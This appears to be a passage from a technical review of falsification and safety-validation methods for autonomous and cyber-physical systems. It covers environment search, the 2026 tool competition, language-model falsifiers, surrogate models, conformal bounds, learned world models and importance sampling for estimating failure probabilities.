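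In a camera-guided car, each image leads to a steering command, the command moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. A tester might decide that the camera will show a wall directly ahead after 3 s, but if the car has turned by then, that image won't match its position. A simulator can produce a consistent series of images only by running the car, so the series is an output of the run. Elimelech and colleagues note that earlier tests of autonomous systems mostly avoided the problem by using simple scenarios, though a few had already used a description of the surroundings as the input.

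Their test car's lidar produces an image of 100 by 50 pixels at every control step, and a run on the longest track takes about 90 steps. Choosing the sensor stream directly would mean choosing 450,000 numbers, and almost no combination of them would correspond to a real scene. By contrast, the test has three obstacles of fixed size, so six coordinates are enough to specify their positions.

The first part of the remedy is therefore to search over environments, where an environment is everything outside the system that can affect it. An environment has properties that apply throughout, such as the shape of the track, and separate elements, such as obstacles, whose number need not be fixed in advance. Standard optimisers usually expect a fixed number of variables and a numerical range for each, and searching over environments removes both restrictions.

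### Changing one environment at a time

The second part of the remedy is a new search method, which they call meta-planning. It adapts the rapidly-exploring random tree, but each node is an environment together with the complete run that took place in it, not a single state. For the car, the search works like this:

1. Place the obstacles at random and simulate a complete run.
2. Choose a node from the tree. Four times out of five, take the run that came closest to a collision. Otherwise, draw a random layout and take the node with the most similar one.
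3. Move some of that node's obstacles by random amounts.
4. Find the first moment at which the car's lidar would have given a different reading.
5. Return the simulation to that moment and run only the remainder.
6. Stop if the car crashes. If not, add the new run to the tree and go back to step 2.

Step 4 takes little computation because it does not require running the controller or the vehicle model. The program follows the old path, generates the lidar reading that the new layout would give at each point, and compares it with the recorded one. If the tester knows the sensor's range and angle, simple geometry may be enough.

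Step 5 brings back an assumption that black-box testing was supposed to avoid, that the simulator can save and restore its state and continue with the obstacles in different places. Without this ability, the method still works but doesn't reduce computation. The shortcut also assumes that an obstacle cannot affect the car before the sensor detects it. Ice that the lidar can't detect would change the car's path while the readings still matched.

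Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on a car whose neural-network controller had learned to drive along a winding track without hitting anything. They compared it with random sampling, an evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation on tracks of three lengths, with 20 searches for each method and track. The table gives the average number of runs needed to find a collision, with the total number of control steps in brackets:

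| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 84 (3,009) | 182 (11,564) | 240 (21,726) |
| Evolutionary search | 96 (3,457) | 193 (12,586) | 211 (19,357) |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 (2,199) | 123 (7,901) | 156 (14,411) |
| Meta-planning, random choice of node | 112 (3,354) | 133 (6,537) | 197 (12,673) |
| Meta-planning, always the closest to collision | 78 (2,509) | 115 (5,503) | 143 (10,372) |
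| Meta-planning, as in the steps above | 57 (1,766) | 96 (4,703) | 110 (7,518) |

On the long track, the full method needed about a third as many control steps as random sampling. Most of the gain came from choosing better layouts. Partial re-simulation shortened the average run by about a quarter, from about 91 steps to 68. If every run had started from the beginning, the total would have been about 10,000 steps, still fewer than for Bayesian optimisation. A tester whose simulator cannot resume from an earlier point in a run could therefore expect to keep most of the benefit.

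The averages are uncertain, though. With random sampling, the number of runs before the first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the standard error over 20 searches is about 22% of the mean. If the other methods vary as much, the gap between 156 and 110 runs could easily be due to chance. But the full method came first on all three tracks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

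The Bayesian search was also at a disadvantage because it used the default settings of a standard software package and treated the obstacles as distinct, although swapping two of them leaves the scene unchanged. The full version of meta-planning also needed some knowledge: a way to move obstacles, a distance to failure and a measure of how similar two layouts are. Elimelech and colleagues do not claim that the method will always beat the alternatives.

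### The 2026 competition

The annual falsification competition compares more tools on more systems. Khandait and colleagues report on eight entrants in 2026. Each had 10 attempts at every requirement it entered, with up to 1,500 runs per attempt. One set of rules let participants choose the shape of the input signals, while the other required piecewise-constant signals with a fixed number of pieces or a minimum piece length.

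The signal format can matter more than the search method. One requirement is that the car with the automatic transmission stay in first gear for at least 2.5 s after shifting into it. When participants could choose the signal shape, random sampling found a violation in one of 10 attempts, after 923 runs. With the prescribed signals, it found one in all 10 attempts, after 21 runs on average.

The next table shows some results for the prescribed signals. The Bayesian optimisation results are from the Ψ-TaLiRo entry. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro uses a language model to suggest inputs. Each figure is the average number of runs in successful attempts. Where any of the 10 attempts failed, brackets show how many succeeded.

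| Requirement | Random | ATheNA (annealing) | Bayesian | ForeSee (evolutionary) | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | None (0) | None (0) | 1,132 (5) | 473 (8) | 31 | 1 |
| Fourth gear, once chosen, lasts 2.5 s | 48 | 119 | 37 | 40 | 23 | 161 |
| If below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 35 for 4 s | 157 | 131 | 305 | 108 | 34 | 31 |
| If below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 50 for 8 s | 472 | 294 (9) | 782 (6) | 252 | 53 | 317 (9) |
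| Gap between the last two of five cars never above 40 | 16 | 33 | 18 | 39 | 5 | 2 |

The established optimisers often did little better than random sampling, and sometimes did worse. But the Bayesian results look worse than they should, because that entry split its 1,500 runs among all of a model's requirements. ForeSee, which was designed for the scale problem, beat random sampling on both requirements that mix engine speed with car speed.

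CRLFal was the most consistent tool in the table, even though its limit was only 100 runs. But it reads the system's outputs during the run and receives a reward at each step based on how the current behaviour contributes to a violation, so it uses much more information than a single score at the end of the run. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner, because no tool was best throughout and some needed tuning for each experiment.

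A competition can also make a system look safer than it is if a tool that could find its failures does not enter. None of the 2026 tools that tried the steam condenser, a benchmark with a neural-network controller, found a violation. FReaK, which searches a surrogate of the system, had found one in each of its 10 attempts in 2025, after 45 runs on average, but it did not enter in 2026.

### Asking a language model

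An engineer asked to make a car exceed a speed of 120 would hold down the accelerator and leave the brake alone, rather than begin with random pedal movements. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether a language model can use the same kind of common sense in place of a numerical optimiser.

Their tool asks the model for one input, simulates it, and adds the result to the next prompt. The prompt keeps the 10 most recent attempts, and the search stops at the first violation or after 100 runs. With the speed requirement, the model has to supply 10 numbers: seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 s. The full prompt contains:

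- the requirement as a temporal-logic formula;
- the name, meaning and permitted range of each input;
- the names of the outputs that the requirement mentions;
- the inputs already tried and their robustness;
- values of those outputs at several times during each run;
- the critical time, which is the moment that determines the robustness, and the output values at that moment.

In the earlier example of the two cars, the critical time would be 1 s. For the transmission, one example in the prompt is a near miss in which the car reached 119.6 after 20 s, so its robustness was about 0.4. The example shows the model how close the attempt came to a failure and when.

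Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared the tool with the previous year's entrants, using the results Khandait (2025) reported in *ARCH-COMP 2025* for signals whose shape participants could choose. With GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the tool ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, it found a violation on the first run in all 10 attempts. It never succeeded on four requirements. On a fifth, involving a neural-network controller, it succeeded in one of 10 attempts, whereas random sampling succeeded every time, after 39 runs on average. The other tools could use up to 1,500 runs, so this tool's lower limit may have prevented some successes.

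Two of the four requirements it never violated concern gear changes. A gear is a whole number, so the robustness often stays at one value, such as 0.5, no matter how the inputs change. Having names for the inputs doesn't help much if the robustness stays the same whether or not an attempt came closer to a violation.

To find out which information mattered, the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5 nano, a still smaller model, and shorter prompts. The shortest one gave only numbered inputs, their ranges and earlier scores:

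| Requirement | Numbers only | Names and formula added | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| If below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 35 for 4 s | 42.6 (7) | 33.9 (9) | 9.7 |
| A timed rule linking two gaps among five cars | 12.0 | 59.0 (5) | 29.0 (7) |
| Three position limits for a magnet, combined | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Names and the formula accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the speed requirement, but the extra information made the search worse for the rule about two gaps. For the magnet, random sampling never found a violation in 10 attempts of up to 1,500 runs, yet the model found one immediately without names, a formula or earlier scores. The list of ranges it was given doesn't show how the magnet behaves. A likely explanation is that the model proposed a regular pattern, such as the same value throughout, which independent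 random draws almost never produce.

The speed violation needs only full throttle and no brake, so a numerical search that began by holding each pedal at its upper or lower limit would find it within four runs. This weakens the researchers' argument that a purely numerical method essentially cannot succeed on the first run. The benchmarks and many of the competition results have also been public for years, so the models' training data may have included similar solutions. A test on a new, unpublished system would be more informative than another comparison on these benchmarks.

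GLLMPro is separate evidence, because another team built it and the competition used the prescribed signals. It too found a violation of the speed requirement on the first run every time, but it needed more than three times as many runs as random sampling to find a violation of the fourth-gear requirement. Language models seem most useful when common sense suggests an extreme input and less useful when failure depends on precise timing.

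They also take time. GPT-5 mini needed about 82 s per attempt on the transmission model, which is acceptable if each simulation takes an hour but wasteful for the pendulum. The method also departs from the strict black-box view because the language model relies heavily on signal names, which a supplier may hide.

### The problem of long runs

The main objection to searching with only inputs and outputs is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the run. Corso and colleagues list this as a basic difficulty of safety validation, because a failure is a whole trajectory. With three possible torques per step, doubling the pendulum's run from 50 to 100 steps squares the number of trajectories, to about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A method that receives only a final score must infer from complete runs which of the 100 torques mattered.

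The number of runs random sampling needs to find a failure depends on what fraction of inputs cause one, not on how many inputs exist. If one input in eight causes a failure, it needs eight runs on average. The transmission model, for example, is required to keep the engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s, and random sampling found a violation after about eight runs in the competition. Random sampling is much less suited to a system like the pendulum, where many weak pushes have to reinforce each other to cause a failure.

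Another reply is to describe the input with fewer numbers. In the obstacle test, a longer track adds control steps but no coordinates, and random sampling needed only about three times as many runs on the longest track as on the shortest. But more obstacles would add coordinates, and if a pedestrian could change direction at every step, the number of coordinates would again grow with the number of steps.

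For the pendulum, the tester could hold each torque for a full second. The input would then have five numbers instead of 50, and with three possible torques the tester would have only 243 trajectories to try. These would not include any in which the torque changes more often than once a second.

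## Learned models, simulators and whether their failures transfer

A tester who can only run a system from start to finish still collects data from every run. Some researchers argue that these data can replace knowledge of how the system works inside. A model fitted to the data gives the tester equations, gradients and a simulator that takes little compute to run. But the system may not fail where the model does, so the tester still has to check each failure on the system itself. Failures found in simulation need the same check, because a simulator is also a model of a real machine.

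### Searching a fitted model

Surrogate-based falsification works as a loop:

1. Run the system on at least one input and record the result.
2. Fit a surrogate to all the runs recorded so far.
3. Search the surrogate for an input that violates the requirement.
4. Run the system on that input.
5. If the system fails, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the new run added.

*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents such a loop for very slow simulators. Its main example is an industrial satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours. At that speed, the 1,500 runs allowed in the falsification competition would take almost three months.

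Their tool, ARIsTEO, fits its first surrogate to a single run, which for the satellite contains about 2.8 million time steps. The user chooses one of seven standard types of equation. The simplest predicts the next output y from recent outputs and inputs u:

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + … + b₁u(t−1) + b₂u(t−2) + …

The software chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error. S-Taliro, an established falsification tool, then searches the surrogate.

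Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-Taliro running directly on five small models. They report that ARIsTEO found 24% more violations in 31% less time. The 24% is in percentage points, since ARIsTEO succeeded in about 48% of attempts on average and S-Taliro in 24%. Nearly three quarters of that difference comes from one model, an automatic transmission. On two smart-home models, ARIsTEO had no clear advantage.

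On the satellite, ARIsTEO found violations of all three requirements, taking four hours each on average. S-Taliro found none in four hours, but that is only enough time for about three satellite runs, so it had almost no chance to search.

### Recovering equations and gradients

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, fit differential equations instead. Their method, FalConN, starts with a run whose input jumps at random between its lower and upper limits. It then trains a small neural network f_θ to predict how fast the state s changes under input u:

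ds/dt = f_known(s, u) + f_θ(s, u)

This is a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. If the tester knows part of the physics, that part goes into f_known and the network learns only the rest.

Next, symbolic regression looks for a short formula that reproduces the network's output. An evolutionary search builds candidates from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, exponentials, sines and cosines. FalConN keeps the candidate that best reproduces whole recorded trajectories, because a formula with very small errors in the rate of change can still drift over a full run.

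The formula has exact derivatives, so the method has gradients even though the system under test supplies none. An optimal-control solver uses them to choose the input at every time step that makes the robustness as low as possible. The minima and maxima in the robustness have corners, so the method replaces them with smooth approximations, such as

min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ −(1/k) · log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ))

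The approximation becomes exact as k grows, but Kötz and colleagues use k = 2 to keep the problem easy to solve. With that value, the smooth minimum of the margins 0.1 and 0.2 is about −0.2, so the solver may treat a safe trajectory as a failure. Running the real system on the proposed input catches such errors.

FalConN was tested on a system in which a neural network controls the position of a magnet floating above a coil. The tester varies the target position. Under two of the three requirements, a magnet that strays from its target by more than a tolerance must return within 2 s and stay there for 1 s. The third combines three limits on the position during the first 3 s. The table gives the average number of system runs in successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets where any of the 10 attempts failed. The other tools' results come from the 2024 competition, under the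 rules that let participants choose the signal shape.

| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK | ARIsTEO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to target, 3% tolerance | 3.0 | 2.0 | 133 (5) | 39 |
| Return to target, 4% tolerance | 2.4 | 31 | None (0) | Not reported |
| Three position limits | 4.8 (6) | 192 | None (0) | Not reported |

FalConN used very few runs, with a limit of 10 per attempt. FReaK, which also searches a surrogate, was more reliable on the third requirement but needed many more runs. The comparison counts runs but not the computing time for training the network, finding a formula and solving the control problem, so it matters most when each run of the system is slow or expensive.

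The evidence covers only one system. Kötz and colleagues chose it because it is the only one in the benchmark set that has several requirements and does not switch between modes. Their method cannot yet handle mode switching. For the first two requirements, the failures also come from a target that keeps moving, so the magnet never has time to settle. An engineer might rewrite those requirements rather than the controller.

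### Where a fitted model is least accurate

A safe system produces mostly safe runs, so a surrogate has little data from the region where failures occur. Dawson and colleagues argue that learned models of a whole system are generally unsuitable for finding rare failures because their training data seldom contain enough failures. Kötz and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate may be inaccurate if no recorded run comes close to a violation.

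The pendulum shows how this can hide a failure. Suppose, as in the reachability example, that gravity accelerates it by 10θ and the controller by −15θ. The controller can supply at most 5 rad/s², just enough to balance gravity at 0.5 rad. If every recorded run stays below 0.1 rad, the controller never reaches this limit, and the surrogate learns a total acceleration of −5θ. At 0.45 rad, the surrogate predicts that the pendulum accelerates back towards upright at 2.25 rad/s², but the real one accelerates at only 0.5 rad/s². Some series of torques that topple the real pendulum will therefore not topple the surrogate.

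Defenders of surrogates say they run the real system on every proposed failure. This removes false alarms but misses the torques that topple only the real pendulum, because the search never proposes them. Refitting the surrogate helps somewhat, since each new run adds data where the surrogate predicts the most danger. But if the surrogate predicts no danger near a failure mode, the search may never collect data there.

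### Error bounds that hold for most runs

A tester could accept an imperfect surrogate if its error had a known limit. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, obtain one with conformal inference, which needs no assumptions about the system's dynamics or the accuracy of the surrogate. Their surrogate predicts a run's robustness directly from its disturbances:

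1. Draw disturbances independently from p(x), run the system on each and compute the robustness.
2. Fit the surrogate to half of the runs.
3. Compute the size of the surrogate's error on each of the n runs in the other half.
4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound d.

For a new run drawn in the same way, the true robustness lies within d of the prediction with probability at least 1 − α, because the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 held-out runs and α = 0.01, d is the 990th smallest error, and a new error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it.

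Fan and colleagues label a region of the input space safe at that confidence level if every prediction in it is above d. They split unclear regions and repeat the procedure. For one requirement on a lane-keeping system, they labelled 77% of the input space safe, 22% unsafe and 1% unknown, with α = 0.05.

They suggest that the method can give the desired guarantee with any number of runs, because a poor surrogate gets a wider bound, but with too few runs the bound becomes infinite. For a model of blood glucose, they list 10 simulations per region, which leaves five held-out errors. For a 95% guarantee, the formula requires the sixth smallest error, which doesn't exist when there are only five. Using the largest of the five as the bound supports a guarantee of only 83%.

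The more serious problem is that the guarantee is an average over all runs, so, as with DryVR's bounds, the dangerous runs may be among the exceptions. Suppose one pendulum rollout in 10,000 fails and the surrogate has a 99% bound. Out of a million rollouts, about 100 would fail, while about 10,000 could fall outside the bound. The surrogate could therefore predict a comfortable margin for every failure, and the guarantee would still hold.

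Choosing a stricter α does not fix the method. To rule out the possibility that the surrogate misjudges every failure, α must be below 0.0001, and the formula then requires at least 10,000 held-out runs to give a finite bound. Random testing needs about as many runs to find its first failure, so the surrogate does not reduce the number of runs needed.

Later work addresses parts of this problem. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) points out that accurate predictions for common modes can compensate for poor ones in rare modes, and aims for a separate guarantee for each mode. That requires held-out runs from every mode, and a tester has none for failures nobody has found yet. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) gives bounds that hold, with a chosen confidence, for the one set of held-out runs the tester has, whereas earlier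 bounds hold on average over many possible sets.

The bounds also assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. According to *PCA-DDReach* (2025), a bound from simulated runs does not extend to the real system without an adjustment for the difference between simulation and reality. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) makes such an adjustment, but it needs a limit on how far the two distributions can differ. Even if a tester could show that the simulator was very accurate, with every event's probability within one percentage point of its real value, a system that failed once in 10,000 simulated runs could still fail once in 100 real ones.

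### Correcting a cheap test with a costly one

Failures found in a simulator sometimes carry over to the real system. In the hardware test by Dawson and colleagues, the worst case from simulation also made the real car crash. But a simulator, like a surrogate, may miss failures of the real machine.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a cheap "proxy" to decide which tests to run on a costly "target". The researchers, from MIT and NVIDIA, do not assume that proxy failures are target failures. They start with a few random target tests and fit a model of target risk to the results. Each round then has four steps:

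1. Select the scenarios least like those already tested on the target.
2. Estimate the target risk of each one, using both the fitted model and the proxy.
3. Keep the scenarios whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and group similar ones together.
4. Test one scenario from each group on the target, then refit the model.

The estimate in step 2 is

risk(x) = r + β · (p₂ − p₁)

Here r is the average predicted target risk in a sample of scenarios near x, p₁ is the average proxy risk in the same sample, and p₂ is the average proxy risk in a second sample near x. The factor β is larger when proxy risk and predicted target risk rise and fall together. If r is 0.6, p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.7, because the lower proxy risk in the first sample indicates that it happened to contain unusually easy scenarios.

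This reduces random error in the estimate but not bias in the fitted model, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge. The variance falls by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two risks. The reduction is therefore at most 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and about 2% for 0.15.

The study covers driving, robot manipulation and legged locomotion, with two of its four tasks in driving:

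| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Motion planning, from the nuPlan driving dataset | Replay of a recorded drive, which the planner cannot influence | Simulation in which the planner drives the car |
| Detecting vehicles, from the KITTI driving dataset | Synthetic copies of the road images | The real images |
| Grasping a can with a robot arm | Photorealistic simulator | Similar simulator with different visual settings and a partly blocked view |
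| Following speed commands with a four-legged robot | Simulation with a learned controller | Real robot with its manufacturer's control mode |

The method found up to twice as many failures as the strongest alternative for the same number of target tests. The gains were smaller on the planning task and the real robot. In planning, about 32% of the method's tests produced failures, compared with 21% to 23% for random testing. On the robot, the failure rates were 60% for the method and 50% for BAMS, an existing method that also uses a proxy, but these come from only two repetitions of 30 tests each. The most severe failures occurred in 20% of the method's robot tests and none of BAMS's. Failures were common in this study too, so it provides little evidence about rare ones.

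The proxy was useful only when it resembled the target. On the vehicle-detection task, where the correlation was about 0.5, 24% of tests were failures with the proxy, compared with 14% to 17% without it. On the planning task, the correlation was only about 0.15 in the regions with failures, and removing the proxy raised the share of failures slightly, from 32% to 35%, although the failures were a little less varied. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found almost no correlation between earlier scores from replayed drives and results from simulations in which the planner drives.

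The only hardware test is weaker evidence about transfer from simulation than it appears. The simulated and real robots used different controllers, so the simulator's realism is not the only difference between them. In many of the real failures, the robot approached the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it, so these failures depend on the size of the enclosure as well as on how the robot walks.

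The robot-arm task gives clearer evidence of missed failures. In some scenarios, the arm grasped the can in the proxy but not in the target, so a search of the proxy alone would not have found these failures.

The method needs a proxy that can run the same scenarios as the target, and a way to describe scenarios so that those with similar descriptions produce similar behavior. It also needs enough tests on the target to fit a risk model, which may be too many when a failure could destroy the vehicle.

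### Learned world models

Developers of robots and cars that steer by camera increasingly use learned world models as simulators, so they don't have to write equations or build a virtual scene. A world model is a neural network, trained mostly on video, that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the chosen action. The policy under test (the program that chooses the actions) responds to the generated images, and the cycle repeats.

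World models can rank policies well. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares a version of the Veo video generator with more than 1,600 trials of a two-armed robot. The generator ranked eight policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) with a real-world leaderboard across eight policies.

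*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies. But in that test the model received each policy's recorded actions, so the policies never responded to the generated images.

The evidence from driving is weaker. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares scores for six versions of a driving policy with road-test results and reports correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The minus signs probably mean that higher scores correspond to fewer incidents, since the paper reports that the rankings match. With only six versions, a correlation of magnitude 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.98. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares its model with another simulator instead of real drives.

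*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checks whether the generated images themselves cause failures. A driving planner made the same go-or-stop decision on real and generated images in 99.0% of frames. Even at that rate, if disagreements were independent between frames, a run of 50 frames would have a 39% chance of containing at least one.

A learned model can rank policies correctly and still predict their failures wrongly. If it halved every policy's success rate, the correlation between predicted and real success rates would still be perfect. A model can also err in the dangerous direction by overestimating success. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies did slightly better in the learned simulator than in reality, even though every test started from a situation like those in the training data.

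In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. They compared why the policies failed in each, at what stage, and which small changes to the scene turned success into failure.

In one example, the policy grasps a cloth and drops it in the real run, but reaches for the basket in the generated run. Both runs count as failures, but an engineer would fix different things. In the two-armed simulator tasks, the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. All seven models, including the one that best predicted overall success, were also poor at showing which policies fail at which stage.

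The result about scene changes matters most for failure search. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate dropped from one scene to the other, for example because an object had moved. The world models understated the drop in 95.2% of these comparisons. A search inside such a model could therefore miss the point at which a small disturbance becomes dangerous. The comparisons used conventional simulators as the reference, so they do not directly measure how far the world models differ from reality.

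World models can still suggest failures to check. The Google DeepMind team edited the first image to add hazards, looked for unsafe behaviour in the generated videos, and reproduced some of that behaviour on the real robot. These examples show that real failures can appear in generated video, but not how many the model misses. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that these models often become much less accurate outside their training data, including in rare interactions between road users.

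### What a tester can control in a world model

Many search methods also need a simulator that can repeat a run exactly, restore an earlier state and assign a probability to each disturbance. *ZYT-World* (2026) lists repeatability as a requirement for testing driving policies. Veo generates each video from random noise, so a tester who can store and reuse that noise should get the same video again if the hardware and software also behave identically. The high correlations with real trials are not evidence of repeatability.

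To restart a run partway through from an earlier image, the tester must also restore whatever history the world model uses, along with any memory in the policy. Restarting from the image alone looks easier than restarting many conventional simulators, but an image is not a Markov state. It does not show how fast an object is moving, how slippery a surface is or what lies behind a box.

The disturbance density is the hardest to supply. Generators of this kind usually draw their noise from a Gaussian distribution, whose density is known exactly, but that density describes how often the model generates an event, not how often it happens in the world. Veo's developers removed unsafe content and near-duplicates from its original training videos, which changes how often events appear in them. Edited scenes have no probability unless the tester assigns one. The number of generated crashes therefore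 does not show how often the real vehicle would crash.

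## Whether the failures found can yield a failure probability

The same problem affects any directed search. It provokes failures on purpose, so the share of its rollouts that fail does not show how often the system would fail in operation. Importance sampling can correct for this if the tester knows both p(x) and how strongly the search favoured each disturbance trajectory.

### Importance sampling

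The tester draws N trajectories from a proposal distribution q(x) and gives each one the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of draws:

P̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}

If q makes a certain failure 1,000 times as likely as p does, that failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. Over many repetitions the estimate averages out to P(fail), as long as q can produce every failure that p can. Its variance is

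Var(P̂) = ( E[w(x)² · 1{f(x) ∉ ψ}] − P(fail)² ) / N, with x drawn from q(x)

The ideal proposal for importance sampling is the failure distribution. Every draw would then fail and have the same weight, P(fail), so the estimate would have zero variance. Testers cannot use this distribution directly because its density depends on P(fail), which is unknown, but most methods are designed to approximate it. A proposal whose draws often fail can still give a poor estimate if a few failures have enormous weights.

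Long runs make such weights likely. Suppose a tester makes each of the pendulum's 50 torques 50% more variable to try to cause more falls. The mean squared weight is then about 1.2 for one torque, 10,000 for all 50, and 10¹⁶ for a run of 200 steps. A proposal in many dimensions therefore has to change p(x) only where the change leads to failure.

### An estimate that is half the true value

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* includes a problem simple enough to solve by hand. The disturbance consists of two independent standard normal numbers, x₀ and x₁, and the system fails when |x₀| and x₁ are both at least 3. The failures lie in two corners of the plane, one starting at (3, 3) and the other at (−3, 3). A standard normal number is at least 3 with probability 0.00135, so

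P(fail) = 2 × 0.00135 × 0.00135 = 3.64 × 10⁻⁶

Random testing needs about 274,000 draws per failure, and about 27 million for an estimate with a standard error of 10%.

Suppose a search has found only the corner at (3, 3), and the tester centres a Gaussian proposal there with the same spread as p. Each draw's weight is e^(9 − 3x₀ − 3x₁), or about 0.00012 at the corner. A quarter of the draws fail. After 100,000 draws, the estimate is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ with an apparent standard error of 1.4%. The estimate looks precise, but it is half the true probability because it leaves out the other corner.

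A draw from this proposal reaches the other corner with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If 20,000 testers each made 100,000 draws, about one of them would see a failure there. That failure would have an average weight of about 3,700 and would raise the tester's estimate to about 0.04, which is 10,000 times too high. The estimator is unbiased only because such rare, huge overestimates balance all the estimates that are too low.

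If the tester places a second Gaussian at (−3, 3) and draws equally from both, the estimate is correct and its standard error is again 1.4%. About 1,800 draws would be enough for a standard error of 10%. The calculation therefore takes few draws once the tester knows about both corners, but the tester cannot tell from the first estimate that a second one exists.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this can happen with an even larger error. Their example is a standard normal variable with two failure regions, one on each side of zero, and a proposal centred on the edge of only one. The estimate converges to the probability of that region alone, and the usual measure of error stays small, even when the missed region is the more likely one. If failures occur above 4 and below −3, a proposal centred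 on 4 gives an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, while the true probability is about 44 times higher.

A common precaution is to take some of the draws from p(x) itself. If a tenth of them come from p, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the huge overestimates. But this does little to find the missing corner. Among 100,000 draws, the 10,000 from p would have only about a 2% chance of including a failure there.

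The exact answer can also be used to check the diffusion paper, which reports a failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for this problem, based on 10 million random draws. That many draws should contain about 36 failures, give or take 6, but the reported probability corresponds to 350. The exponent is probably a misprint, since 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ would mean 35 failures. Neither figure fits the paper's statement that random sampling supplied 1,000 reference failures for every problem, so the paper must have used more draws or fewer reference failures for this one.

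### Reaching rare failures in stages

The cross-entropy method builds its proposal gradually. Corso and colleagues describe the version that testers use for rare failures:

1. Choose a family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and start with a member close to p(x).
2. Draw N trajectories from the current proposal and run the system on each.
3. Set a temporary robustness threshold that between 1% and 20% of the rollouts fall below.
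4. Weight these rollouts by p(x)/q(x), refit the proposal to them, and return to step 2.
5. When the threshold reaches the failure level, estimate P(fail) from the weighted failures.

The refit in step 4 is easy for a Gaussian because the new centre is the weighted average of the selected trajectories. But a single Gaussian that covers both corners of the example has to be centred between them, where no failures occur, and one that covers only one corner gives half the true probability.

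Arief and colleagues observed the second outcome on a similar problem with two failure regions. With a single Gaussian, the estimate was consistently about 50% too low, while the apparent relative error stayed below 5% at all but the most extreme setting. Using two Gaussians fixed the underestimate. In another test, the system failed whenever a point with five normally distributed coordinates lay outside a ball around the origin, so there were failures in every direction. Estimates were too low even with 25 to 75 Gaussians, though adding more reduced the error.

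Multilevel splitting does not need a family of distributions. It writes the failure probability as a product of larger probabilities, each for reaching one robustness level from the previous one. If each level keeps the most dangerous tenth of the samples, the example takes six levels:

3.64 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.364

At each level, the algorithm discards the safer samples, copies the remaining ones to restore the original number, and moves the copies by a random walk that stays below the current level. The algorithm relies on this walk to spread the copies across all the dangerous regions. If no samples remain in one region, the walk may never return there. A failure mode whose robustness stays high until just before the crash is particularly likely to disappear at an early level. In the two-region test by Arief and colleagues, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

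Corso and colleagues report that splitting scales to many dimensions better than the cross-entropy method, while the diffusion paper argues that random-walk methods perform poorly in high-dimensional problems. Both could be true, because the cross-entropy method's fixed family of distributions may fail at a lower dimension than splitting's random walk.

Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2020, also works in stages but uses gradients. It builds a series of overlapping distributions between p(x) and the failures. If uₖ is the formula for one of them before scaling and Zₖ is its total, the ratio between neighbouring totals is

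Zₖ₊₁ / Zₖ = Eₖ[√(uₖ₊₁/uₖ)] / Eₖ₊₁[√(uₖ/uₖ₊₁)]

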